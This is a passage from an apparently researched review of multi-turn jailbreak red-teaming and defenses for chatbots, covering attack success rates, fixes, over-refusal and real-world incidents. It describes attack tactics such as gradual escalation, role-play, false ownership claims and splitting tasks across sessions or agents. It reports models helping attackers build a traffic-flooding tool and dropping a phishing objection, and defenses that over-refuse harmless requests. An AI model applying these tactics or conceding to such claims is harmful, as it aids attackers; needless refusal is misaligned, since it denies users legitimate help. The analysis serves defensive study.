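Liu and colleagues extended the test of Llama 2 to 20 turns, where the guarantee was that the model would stay safe at least 2% of the time, and it did so 22% of the time. In every case, the model stayed safe more often than the guarantee required, and they take this as confirmation that the bound holds in practice. An attack disproves a worst-case guarantee if it succeeds more often than the guarantee allows, but a weak attack's failure to do so is little evidence that the guarantee holds. This attack followed ten fixed templates and did not adapt to the model's replies, which the researchers acknowledge makes it weaker than the original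 Crescendo.

Stronger attacks can succeed much more often. The same paper cites success rates of 96% to 98% for X-Teaming against leading models. These results do not contradict the guarantee, which covers only attackers who change a few characters in a reference message, up to five in the main tests.

In the library, the limit would allow an attacker to write "Who is the murdrer?" in place of the correctly spelled question. It would also allow adding "not" to a sentence, which would change its meaning. But asking about alibis instead of the murderer would exceed the limit, as would most of the moves that make a multi-turn attack work. Liu and colleagues say that their framework could use a limit on changes of meaning instead, if someone supplied a way to certify each turn against such changes. That certification is difficult because there are far more ways to rephrase or redirect a question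 than to misspell it.

Within these limits, they suggest that developers could use the method before release to find weak modes or set a maximum conversation length. With β at 0.98 and a tolerated risk of 10%, the maximum would be five turns. Few chat services could accept so short a limit, and it would not stop an attacker from starting a new conversation.

### Ranking failures by how easily users reach them

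A developer that can't test every conversation might still find out which failures take the least effort to reach. Burden and colleagues propose two measures of that effort. Conversational length is the total length of the user's messages. Conversational complexity is the amount of information in those messages, defined by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a text. A thousand random letters are much more complex by this measure than the letter "a" repeated a thousand times, which a very short program can print.

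No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so Burden and colleagues estimate it with a language model:

CC ≈ Σ −log₂ p(u_i | h_{i−1})

where u_i is the user's i-th message, h_{i−1} is the conversation before it, and p is the probability that the language model gives to that message. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. Obvious follow-up questions add little, and strange messages add a lot.

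They illustrate the difference with three short conversations that all lead to the same dangerous instructions. The complexity figures come from Llama 2.

| The user's side | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One long message that sets up a film scene | 2,224 | 352 |
| One short string of near-gibberish | 128 | 134 |
| Two plain messages | 504 | 115 |

The gibberish is by far the shortest, but few people would think of it. The two plain messages have the lowest complexity, and Burden and colleagues find them the most worrying because an ordinary user could easily write them. The three rank in the same order with two other language models.

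They also applied the measure to a real conversation, the journalist Kevin Roose's long exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot eventually declared its love for him and described destructive fantasies. The complexity of Roose's messages rose sharply when he first mentioned a "shadow self" and again when he asked the chatbot to imagine what it might do. It fell for a while when he changed the subject.

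Results from about 40,000 of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations are less encouraging. Harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex than harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Length and complexity had a correlation of 0.949, so complexity added little information beyond length. Success may also make conversations longer, since testers who get a refusal may give up early.

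Burden and colleagues trained a program to predict harm from the two measures alone. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, it would pick the harmful one 82% of the time if the conversations were with a model without safety training, and 62% of the time if they were with a model trained with human feedback, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest using the measures to select conversations for closer review, not to decide which are harmful.

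The relevant measure for ranking failures is the complexity of the simplest conversation that produces a given harm. A red team can find only the simplest one among those it tried, and a conversation it never ran may produce the same harm more simply.

The complexity of the simplest harmful conversation also depends on how many harmful conversations the data contains. Burden and colleagues compared the simplest ones across four types of model and saw an improvement over the model without safety training. But one of the safer types had only 22 clearly harmful conversations, compared with 1,401 for that model. The simplest of 22 will usually be more complex than the simplest of 1,401, even if the models are equally easy to attack.

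The complexity measure also assumes that users write their own messages. Copying a published attack takes almost no effort, however strange the wording. The measure is therefore better suited to failures that ordinary users might reach than to attacks that people share.

### How deep tests go

The researchers behind the main multi-turn studies chose very different limits on conversation length.

| Test | Longest conversation |
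|---|---|
| FERRET | 3 turns |
| MM-ART | 5 turns |
| Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, main test | 5 turns |
| Perez and colleagues | 8 turns |
| MUSE | 10 turns |
| MT-JailBench, limited budget | 10 exchanges, including retries |
| AMT-X | 15 turns |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 turns |
| Sterna and colleagues | 30 turns |

The people who tested Google DeepMind's model for STAR averaged 16.4 turns, more than most of these limits allow. A limit can also change the result, as it did when AMT-X stopped at seven turns instead of nine.

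Official definitions can leave the length of a test conversation open. In *AI 700-2*, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "model testing", which uses a fixed set of prompts, from "red teaming", in which human testers try to get an application to break its guardrails. Neither definition mentions turns, so a fixed set of prompts could include scripted conversations, and a human tester could stop after one message.

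Requiring a minimum number of turns would not guarantee much by itself. A tester could meet a ten-turn rule with nine polite questions and one blunt request. A more useful rule would also specify where the conversations come from, how to score them and what failure rate is acceptable. It might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of ten-turn conversations with a named attacker model contain a harmful reply. A developer could meet that rule with 300 independent conversations, none containing a harmful reply. But a developer who knew the attacker model in advance could train its own model against it, and passing would then be weak evidence of how the developer's model handles anyone else.

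## Whether fixes built on these findings hold up

A developer who finds a conversation that leads to harm can retrain the model, add a filter, or change the model's instructions and the product's rules. In the library example, retraining would mean replacing the reply that identifies the murderer with a refusal and training the assistant on the corrected conversation. A filter would read the conversation so far and block that reply before it reached the reader. The library could also add a warning about indirect questions to the assistant's instructions, or end a chat after several questions about how a novel ends.

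Any of these fixes would probably block the four questions about alibis. They might not block a question about which characters return in the sequel, and they might prevent the assistant from helping a reader who has forgotten where the butler was.

### Early repairs

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan and colleagues asked people to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept as safe, retrained the classifier on the messages that fooled it, and repeated the process. The retrained classifiers were harder to fool. The researchers also found that whether a message is offensive can depend on the conversation around it. Xu and colleagues then built safety measures from their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection of about 5,000 conversations with three chatbots.

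For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 people to attack chatbots, mostly in conversations of one to four turns, and collected 38,961 attacks. After each message, the attacker received two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is.

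The researchers compared four kinds of chatbot, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The first was a language model given one example conversation to imitate, and the second was given 14. The third wrote 16 replies and kept the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write replies that the preference model would score highly.

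The RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they got larger, as measured by the preference model's scores, while the other three kinds did not. But Ganguli and colleagues note that RLHF trains a chatbot to raise that score, so good scores were to be expected. Size made no clear difference to the attackers' own ratings of their success. Those ratings are noisy, since reviewers who reread 1,000 of the attacks often disagreed about which had worked. But each chatbot faced more than 1,100 attacks, so noise alone would not easily hide a large trend.

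The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the red-team data. The preference model learned from both that data and a separate set of choices about helpfulness, and only the RLHF chatbots were trained on its scores. To measure the attacks' contribution, Anthropic would have needed another RLHF chatbot whose preference model had learned only from the helpfulness data. The larger chatbots also had larger preference models, so some of the improvement with size may come from better scoring during training.

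The chatbots that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack by the attackers' ratings, but Ganguli and colleagues thought they tended to be harmless by being evasive. Anthropic's staff also got past the RLHF chatbot by asking it to play a malevolent character, a method that does not appear in the released attacks.

### Attacks that the fix was not built from

More recent fixes use conversations written by other language models. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack of the same name and XGuard-Train, a training set built with it that has 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests. Where an attack had succeeded, the researchers replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They trained two models on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with ordinary instruction data. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the ordinary data,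 either alone or combined with SafeMTData, an earlier set built with an attack called ActorAttack.

A refusal at the harmful turn may come too late if the earlier replies have already given most of the answer away. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, therefore judged each reply by how the conversation ended. They trained an attacker model and a target model in turns for three rounds. At a given point s in a conversation, they generated two possible replies, r and r′, and continued the conversation from each. They then adjusted the target model towards

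log [π_new(r|s) / π_old(r|s)] − log [π_new(r′|s) / π_old(r′|s)] = η(R − R′)

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the adjustment, R and R′ are the scores of the two endings, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the conversation ends better after r, the model becomes more likely to choose r over r′. The scores reward helpfulness as well as safety, so refusing everything would not be the best strategy.

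*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a defense with the same name as an attack discussed earlier, trains a model to analyze the conversation before each reply. The model lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then rates an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's aims, and decides whether to answer fully, answer with caution or decline. The training data included 4,000 attack conversations from five published attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

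Each of these teams tested its fix against at least one attack that was not used to generate the training conversations. The table shows attack success rates before and after each fix. For the Llama-3.1 and Qwen models that Rahman and colleagues trained, "before" means the copy trained only on ordinary data. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published rates.

| Repair | Model | Attack used to build it | Other attack |
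|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack, 79.0% → 21.4% | X-Teaming, 85.5% → 91.8% |
| SafeMTData | Llama-3.1-8B | ActorAttack, 44.0% → 8.9% | X-Teaming, 80.5% → 49.1% |
| SafeMTData | Qwen-2.5-7B | ActorAttack, 21.4% → 8.8% | X-Teaming, 79.2% → 77.4% |
| XGuard-Train | Llama-3.1-8B | X-Teaming, 80.5% → 22.6% | ActorAttack, 44.0% → 18.9% |
| XGuard-Train | Qwen-2.5-7B | X-Teaming, 79.2% → 40.9% | ActorAttack, 21.4% → 18.2% |
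| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | Its own attacker, 74.5% → 23.5% | ActorAttack, 43.5% → 12.5%; RedQueen, 57.5% → 19.5% |
| Miah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of five, 79.0% → 12.5% | Average of two, 64.6% → 19.6% |

Each fix greatly reduced the success of the attack it was based on. Their effect on other attacks ranged from a large reduction to none. A developer who trained Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData and retested it only with ActorAttack would have thought the problem largely solved, but X-Teaming still succeeded on nine out of ten requests. XGuard-Train gave Qwen little protection against ActorAttack, though that attack was not very successful before the training.

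Miah and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on XGuard-Train, using seven attacks. The training reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 90.8% to 58.3% and the average for the other six attacks from 72.2% to 42.1%. In this test, the fix worked about as well against unfamiliar attacks as against X-Teaming, which had produced the training data. The result is useful partly because it comes from a competing team with no reason to favor XGuard-Train.

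MTSA's target model may have met tactics in training similar to those in the "other" attacks used to test it. Guo and colleagues gave their attacker model strategies based on a classification of published multi-turn attacks, for which they cite the papers on ActorAttack and RedQueen, among others. Miah and colleagues ran a stronger test by keeping two whole attacks and 120 harmful goals out of the training data. Their repair reduced attack success by 84% for the five attacks in the training data and by 70% for the two left out.

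In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a related problem outside red-teaming conversations. When they trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not. This suggests that adding each discovered failure to the training data may teach a model less than the improved test score implies. Some less direct training carried over better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

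### Larger budgets and attackers who know about the fix

How often a repaired model still fails depends heavily on how long the attacker tries. Rahman and colleagues give two success rates for X-Teaming against Llama-3.1-8B after training on XGuard-Train. Their discussion gives 22.6%, presumably with the standard budget of ten plans and seven turns per conversation. Their results table gives 52.2%, with a note that the attacker had its largest budget of 50 plans and ten turns. The table's 80.5% for the model before this training has no such note, so the fall from 80.5% to 52.2% probably understates the benefit of the training at equal budgets. But a larger budget can restore much of the attacker's lost success.

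The limit on turns affected attack success even more for a model repaired with SafeMTData. With ten plans per goal, X-Teaming succeeded 19.5% of the time when limited to two turns and 92.7% when allowed eight. A short retest could therefore miss failures that appear in conversations only a few turns longer.

Miah and colleagues therefore measured the attacker's cost as well. If an attack uses an average budget b per goal and succeeds on a share ASR of goals, each success costs

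c = b / ASR

They divided this cost for the repaired model by the cost for the original. The ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122 across the seven attacks, and most were between 5 and 12. The highest was for an attack called ICON, whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%. ICON succeeded on only two of the 120 goals against the repaired model, so one more success would have lowered its ratio to about 80.

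Most of these tests include attacks that adapt within a conversation, such as Crescendo and X-Teaming. A more determined attacker would study the fix and design or train a new attack to defeat it. MTSA comes closest to testing this, since its attacker learned from conversations with successive versions of the target. But both models were updated together at the end of each round, so the final attacker had never trained against the final target. Training only the attacker for one more round would have shown whether the final fix could withstand an attacker trained against it.

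The model that analyzes conversations did not face such an opponent either. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the format of the analysis could try to manipulate the analysis, or write messages that avoid the 11 signs of manipulation on its list. Li and colleagues at Scale AI had already shown that a defense can look weaker against human attackers than against the automated attacks its developers tested.

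### Filters and instructions

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a filter that updates a risk score as the conversation goes on. In its simplest form, the score is

risk = 0.35D + 0.45I + 0.20C

where D measures how far the subject has moved from where the conversation began, I measures how much sensitive information the model has revealed, and C measures whether its refusals are becoming less frequent.

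In pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation, this sum scored the harmful one higher only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of harmless ones. A small neural network that combined these signals with others, such as the length of each reply, ranked 99% of pairs correctly and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless conversations.

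However, the network had trained on conversations from the same generator as the test. The researchers also left one kind of attack out of training and tested on it. A version of the network designed to generalize ranked about 65% of pairs correctly after training on four other kinds, but did worse than guessing after training on only two. A network trained only on generated conversations ranked 92% of pairs correctly when tested on attacks written by people. But the human attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so it may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

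Such clues can be very crude. Mishra and colleagues examined one public collection in which every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly. To prevent this in their own benchmark, they made all conversations the same length.

Giving the whole conversation to an existing safety filter may work better. Qwen3Guard, without any training on the benchmark, correctly ranked 99.7% of the pairs with human attacks. Llama Guard 3 correctly ranked only 69.5%, although both were nearly perfect on the generated conversations. Mishra and colleagues argue that their network is still useful where reading the full transcript would be too slow. They measured detection, not whether blocking the flagged conversations would have made the attacks fail.

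Miah and colleagues did measure this for other filters, and compared them with retraining and an instruction. Every defense in the table was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, or a retrained version of it, against the same seven attacks. The last two columns show how often the model fully answered harmless requests that sound like they might be harmful, taken from two collections, PHTest and XSTest.

| Defense | Type | Average attack success | PHTest answered | XSTest answered |
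|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Self-Reminder | Instruction | 44.0% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Filter | 55.1% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| NBF | Filter | 50.6% | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| XGuard-Train | Retraining on conversations | 44.4% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | Retraining on conversations | 37.5% | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| STAIR | Retraining on single prompts | 31.4% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
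| Miah and colleagues | Retraining on conversations | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

The filters' effectiveness varied widely between attacks, which their averages don't show. NBF, which evaluates where a conversation is heading, reduced ICON's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5% but X-Teaming's only from 90.8% to 85.8%. A team that tested NBF against ICON alone would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

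Reminding the model to behave safely reduced successful attacks about as much as XGuard-Train did, without retraining, but the model then answered many fewer harmless requests. Instructions can work better in a finished product, as the chat site's own instructions did in Anthropic's child-safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1. The system card does not show which failures, if any, those instructions were written to fix, so the result supports instructions in general, not fixes based on multi-turn findings.

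### The cost to harmless requests

STAIR stopped more attacks than most of the other defenses but fully answered fewer than half of the PHTest requests. Attack success should not be the only measure of a fix, because a model that refused every request would stop every attack but be useless.

Miah and colleagues avoided this problem almost entirely, probably because they trained the model on sensitive but harmless conversations as well as attacks. But their two tests of harmless requests use single prompts, so they do not show whether a nurse who asks increasingly detailed questions about overdoses would still get answers at the end. A defense against gradual attacks is likely to misjudge that kind of conversation. The model detected almost no signs of manipulation in ordinary multi-turn conversations, but those covered non-sensitive subjects.

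It is unclear whether MTSA makes models refuse more harmless requests. Guo and colleagues write that the final model's rate of wrongful refusals rose by 5.62%, but in their results table the XSTest score for such refusals improved on both models, falling from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 on Llama 2. General conversational ability changed little; Zephyr's score on one standard test fell from 78.35 to 77.45.

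Fixes can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. After training on ordinary data, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 70% of a set of school math problems correctly. The copy trained with SafeMTData answered 33% correctly, and the copy trained with XGuard-Train answered 63%. The Llama copies showed no comparable loss, so the damage may be specific to one combination of model and data.

### Whether conversations make better training data than single messages

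These results show that training on failed conversations can make attacks less successful. They do not show that conversations were necessary, because neither Rahman and colleagues nor Miah and colleagues trained a matching copy of the model on single-message failures.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, come closest to the missing comparison. They worked with small Qwen models that process images as well as text. In their full method, the model first learns from 12,934 safe and helpful conversations, averaging about six turns. It then practices against another model that adapts its attacks to the replies. Each practice conversation earns the reward

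R = λm + (1 − λ)a

where m is the score of the worst reply, a is the average score and λ sets the balance between them. If nine replies score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9. With λ at one half, the reward is only 0.45, so one bad reply can't hide among nine good ones.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers also tried training on single-turn data. The table shows the share of multi-turn test conversations that met their standards for safety and for helpfulness.

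| Training data | Method | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Single-turn | Learning from examples | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| Single-turn | Examples, then practice | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| Multi-turn | Learning from examples | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Multi-turn | Examples, then practice | 55.5% | 70.2% |

Multi-turn training clearly worked better here, but the evidence does not establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that it is necessary for safety in conversation. The training and test conversations came from the same pipeline, so the models with multi-turn training were tested on the kind of conversation they had been trained on. Even if both training sets had the same number of examples, six-turn conversations would also contain about six times as many replies to learn from.

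A better single-turn method also narrowed the gap or reversed it, depending on the model's size. SaFeR-VLM, an earlier method that trains on single-turn data, met the safety standard in 32.4% of conversations with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.6% for learning from multi-turn examples. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SaFeR-VLM reached 55.2% and learning from multi-turn examples reached 50.3%. The full multi-turn method did best, at 64.9%.

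Stronger evidence that conversations may not be necessary comes from the other 2026 paper called *TRACE*, which proposed adding up the risks at each turn. It tests a repair trained on only 400 harmful requests, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. The method compares the original model with a copy that has lost its ability to refuse. For each word or piece of a word in the safe reply, it calculates

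G_j = r_j + λG_{j+1}

where r_j is how much more likely the original model is than the copy to write piece j, on a logarithmic scale. G_j adds a discounted share of the same difference for everything that follows. This gives extra weight to words that lead into a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot help", and not only to the refusal itself. A second part of the training makes the unsafe replies less likely.

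One method of training on single-message failures cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 59.9% to 27.1%. None of the attacks had supplied training data, and five of them adapted their messages to the repaired model. Seven other training methods used the same 400 requests with much less success, and five of them left Llama more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, on average, than it had been before training. Whether training on single-message failures helps in conversation can therefore depend on the training method.

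The paper also gives a condition under which such a repair carries over. Suppose training reduces the chance of a harmful next word by a factor of e^Δ after a single message. If moving the same request into a conversation changes the relevant chances by a factor of at most e^ε, before and after training, then the chance in the conversation falls by at least

e^(Δ − 2ε)

If a fix makes a harmful response to a single message a hundred times less likely, and conversation raises or lowers that likelihood by at most threefold both before and after the fix, the chance of a harmful response in conversation would fall at least elevenfold. But a new attack may raise the chance by more than threefold. Training on multi-turn conversations leaves the same uncertainty, because any training set contains only a finite number of them.

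After this repair, the model refused 17.2% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.5%. A milder setting reduced this to 12.2% while keeping average attack success at 31.3%. The published tables also appear to contain copying errors. The success rates for the unrepaired Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B on all seven multi-turn attacks, and some results for rival methods are the same on two models. I would trust the exact margins less than the general finding that single-message training can help in conversation.

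Comparisons between existing defenses also show no consistent advantage for those built from conversations. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, their attacker succeeded 48.5% of the time after repair with MART, which uses single-turn red-teaming, and 52.5% after repair with HARM, which uses multi-turn red-teaming. MTSA did much better than both, but it also differs from MART in its attacker, scoring and training method. Miah and colleagues compared STAIR, which was trained on single prompts, with a model trained on conversations. They used two attacks that were new to both defenses. One succeeded 24.2% of the time against STAIR and 20.0% against the model trained on conversations, and the other succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The differences were five goals out of 120 for the first attack and one for the second. The model trained on conversations was much better at answering harmless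 requests.

Multi-turn fixes also seem to help with some single-message requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack, succeeded within ten attempts on 90.8% of goals against the original Llama-3.1-8B and on 38.3% against the version that Miah and colleagues had trained on conversations. MTSA lowered Zephyr's rate of harmful replies to a set of single questions from 24.5% to 11.5%. But XGuard-Train had little effect on disguised single-message requests. Harmful replies fell from 25.8% to 23.7% on Llama and rose from 27.3% to 28.8% on Qwen.

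Red-teaming conversations can supply useful training data, and the best defense in the seven-attack comparison used them. It is not yet known whether they supply better data than an equal number of single-message failures, and there are several ways to define "equal". A six-turn conversation contains six replies but perhaps only one useful lesson, and it may take much more work to write and check than a single message.

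## Whether red-teaming has been shown to reduce harm in real use

Researchers judged all of these fixes by what a model wrote in a test. A fix protects people only if the failure also occurs in real use and the developer releases the fix and it works there. The users it stops must also not get the same help by rephrasing the request or moving to another system, and the text it prevents must be of a kind that would have led to harm.

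A rough estimate of the harm prevented in a month multiplies these together:

N · f · (1 − s) · h

N is the number of real conversations in which the failure would have occurred, and f is the share of them in which the fix stops it. Of the users in those stopped conversations, s is the share who get the same help anyway, and h is the chance that the help leads to harm. Suppose N is 10,000 a month, f is 65%, s is 50%, and h is 1 in 1,000. The fix then prevents about three harms a month. If every user got the same help anyway, the fix would prevent none, but the developer would still measure a 65% improvement in tests.

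Even this estimate may be too high, because the people most determined to do harm are probably the most likely to try elsewhere. It also leaves out any harm the fix causes by making the model refuse people who need an answer.

Red-teaming mostly provides information about f. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which compares the main red-teaming datasets, reports that one with 30,207 question-and-answer pairs defines harm by jailbreak success and unsafe output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare this content with what a motivated person could do using a web search. The chance that the content leads to harm therefore has to be assumed.

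An arXiv search for papers since June 2025 on whether red-teaming reduces real harm returned six candidates, none of which appears to measure that effect. The search did not cover randomized or staggered releases, before-and-after studies of real traffic, or what users do after a refusal, so relevant work on those may exist.

### OpenAI's estimates from real conversations

The closest evidence is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an announcement about changes to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI compared the August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5 with an update, which it released on October 3 according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

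OpenAI first wrote detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and what makes a reply good or bad. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the models' replies. OpenAI trained the model to follow the guides and used them to track its replies before and after release. It also ran tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The table shows the share of test replies that fell short, calculated from OpenAI's compliance rates, and the estimated reduction in such replies in real use.

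| Subject | Fell short in tests | Reduction in tests | Reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Few developers publish both test results and real-use estimates for the same change. Here the improvement seems to have carried over to real conversations, though for two of the three subjects it was smaller than in the tests. Some agreement is to be expected because the same guides defined a good reply in both, so a mistake the guides don't cover would not be counted in either.

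Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and sent some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced parental controls for the same period. In late September, the head of ChatGPT said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive subject. This could have changed which conversations the default model answered. No group of users kept the old arrangements, so nobody can separate the effect of the new training from the effects of the other changes. The self-harm estimate explicitly includes additional safeguards as well as the improved model.

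Red-teaming's contribution is even harder to isolate, because OpenAI drew on its tests, real conversations, user research and clinicians' advice. It did not compare fixes built from single messages with fixes built from whole conversations. It did create a test of long conversations chosen for being likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them.

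The conversations that matter are also so rare that they are hard to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a detector that found 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 450 correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The cases its system misses are probably the subtle ones, which the chatbot may also tend to miss.

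Human reviews give some support to the improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The reviewers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-4o is older than the model used for the 65% and 80% estimates, so these results do not directly confirm them.

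Even if the estimates are right, harm may not have fallen in proportion to undesired replies. OpenAI counts every reply that does not fully comply with its guides as undesired, so the count could include both a kind reply that omits a hotline and one that encourages suicide. It reports the percentage reductions in real use but not the rates before and after. Most importantly, it does not report what happened to the users. Better replies may well have helped some of them, but OpenAI could not tell how many without knowing whether they later hurt themselves, sought treatment or recovered.

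OpenAI has since added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risk that becomes clear only over several messages. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. This suggests that multi-turn failures can be addressed without making everyday replies worse, but the comparison did not measure whether the summaries reduce harm in real use.

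### Misuse spread over several conversations

For *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco Talos security researchers collected logs from attackers who used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so careful attackers are probably underrepresented, and the logs can't show how often attackers in general succeed.

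Most of the methods were simple. Attackers often got help just by claiming to own the target system or by saying the work was part of a security contest. A single-turn test can cover claims like these. But attackers also split harmful projects across several sessions and files, so that no single session contained the whole plan.

A test confined to one conversation would miss this, however many turns it allowed. Testers would need to pursue one goal through several conversations, carry files from one to the next, and judge the finished product as well as the individual replies. The harm might be visible only through monitoring that covers a whole account, or several accounts. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack toolkit that went further, splitting the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full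 objective.

Other cases in the logs resemble the failures that multi-turn tests look for. One attacker asked for a program to overwhelm websites with traffic, and said it was for testing a home network. The model asked some questions and then built it. It began to object only after the basic program was working, when the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. A test that scores only the final turn could have recorded this conversation as a refusal.

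In another case, a bulk emailer worked on a mailing system over five sessions. The model warned that the plan was close to phishing, but withdrew its objection after the emailer claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of his site. It also invented an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists.

The logs also contain a direct example of substitution. When one model refused, an attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. So s in the formula is above zero for this kind of misuse, but one example isn't enough to estimate it.

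Some of the AI's help was clearly put to use. One attacker used AI to build a tool that broke into servers and collected passwords and source code, and part of the tool's output folder held 3,048 files. The model also wrote messages for the bulk emailer's later campaign to promote a mobile game, but the logs don't show whether anyone sent them. A fix that stopped the first piece of work and a fix that stopped the second might look equally successful in a test, although they would have prevented very different amounts of harm.

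### Failures in products already on the market

Testers have continued to find failures in released chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates questions for Congress. In spring 2026, its staff tried to get plans for a bombing from two of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and plans for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. Safeguards on all four stopped some requests, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours.

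According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, GAO's methods included role-play, disguised requests and conversations that moved gradually through harmless-looking steps. The results show that a persistent user could get past the safeguards in finished products. GAO withheld the prompts, so readers can't tell how much the gradual conversations contributed.

The failure rate depends on whether one counts replies or goals. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that, according to GAO's Kevin Walsh, one company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and found roughly equal numbers of harmless answers, refusals and redirections towards something safer. OpenAI reviewed 325 replies and said that three fell short of its policies. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, but an attacker needs only the few replies that help. By GAO's count,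 ChatGPT failed on the only goal it was tested on.

OpenAI later sent the same requests to GPT-6 Astra. The model refused the requests that had led to the three bad replies and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives, according to FedScoop and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. This is a good sign, but OpenAI only repeated the original requests, and investigators who had started with GPT-6 Astra would have tried something else when it refused.

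The tests also do not show how much more dangerous the chatbots made an attacker. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what someone could do without a chatbot. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. Experts found the plans largely viable, though some of the chatbots' information was wrong, including maps and the date of an event. GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the chatbots.

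In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Each turn was also another attempt, so this doesn't show that a multi-turn conversation was necessary. The article's headline gives an attack success rate of 88%, but that shouldn't be read as the rate for biology, because it matches the highest rate in Cisco's May study of 15 models on many subjects (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026).

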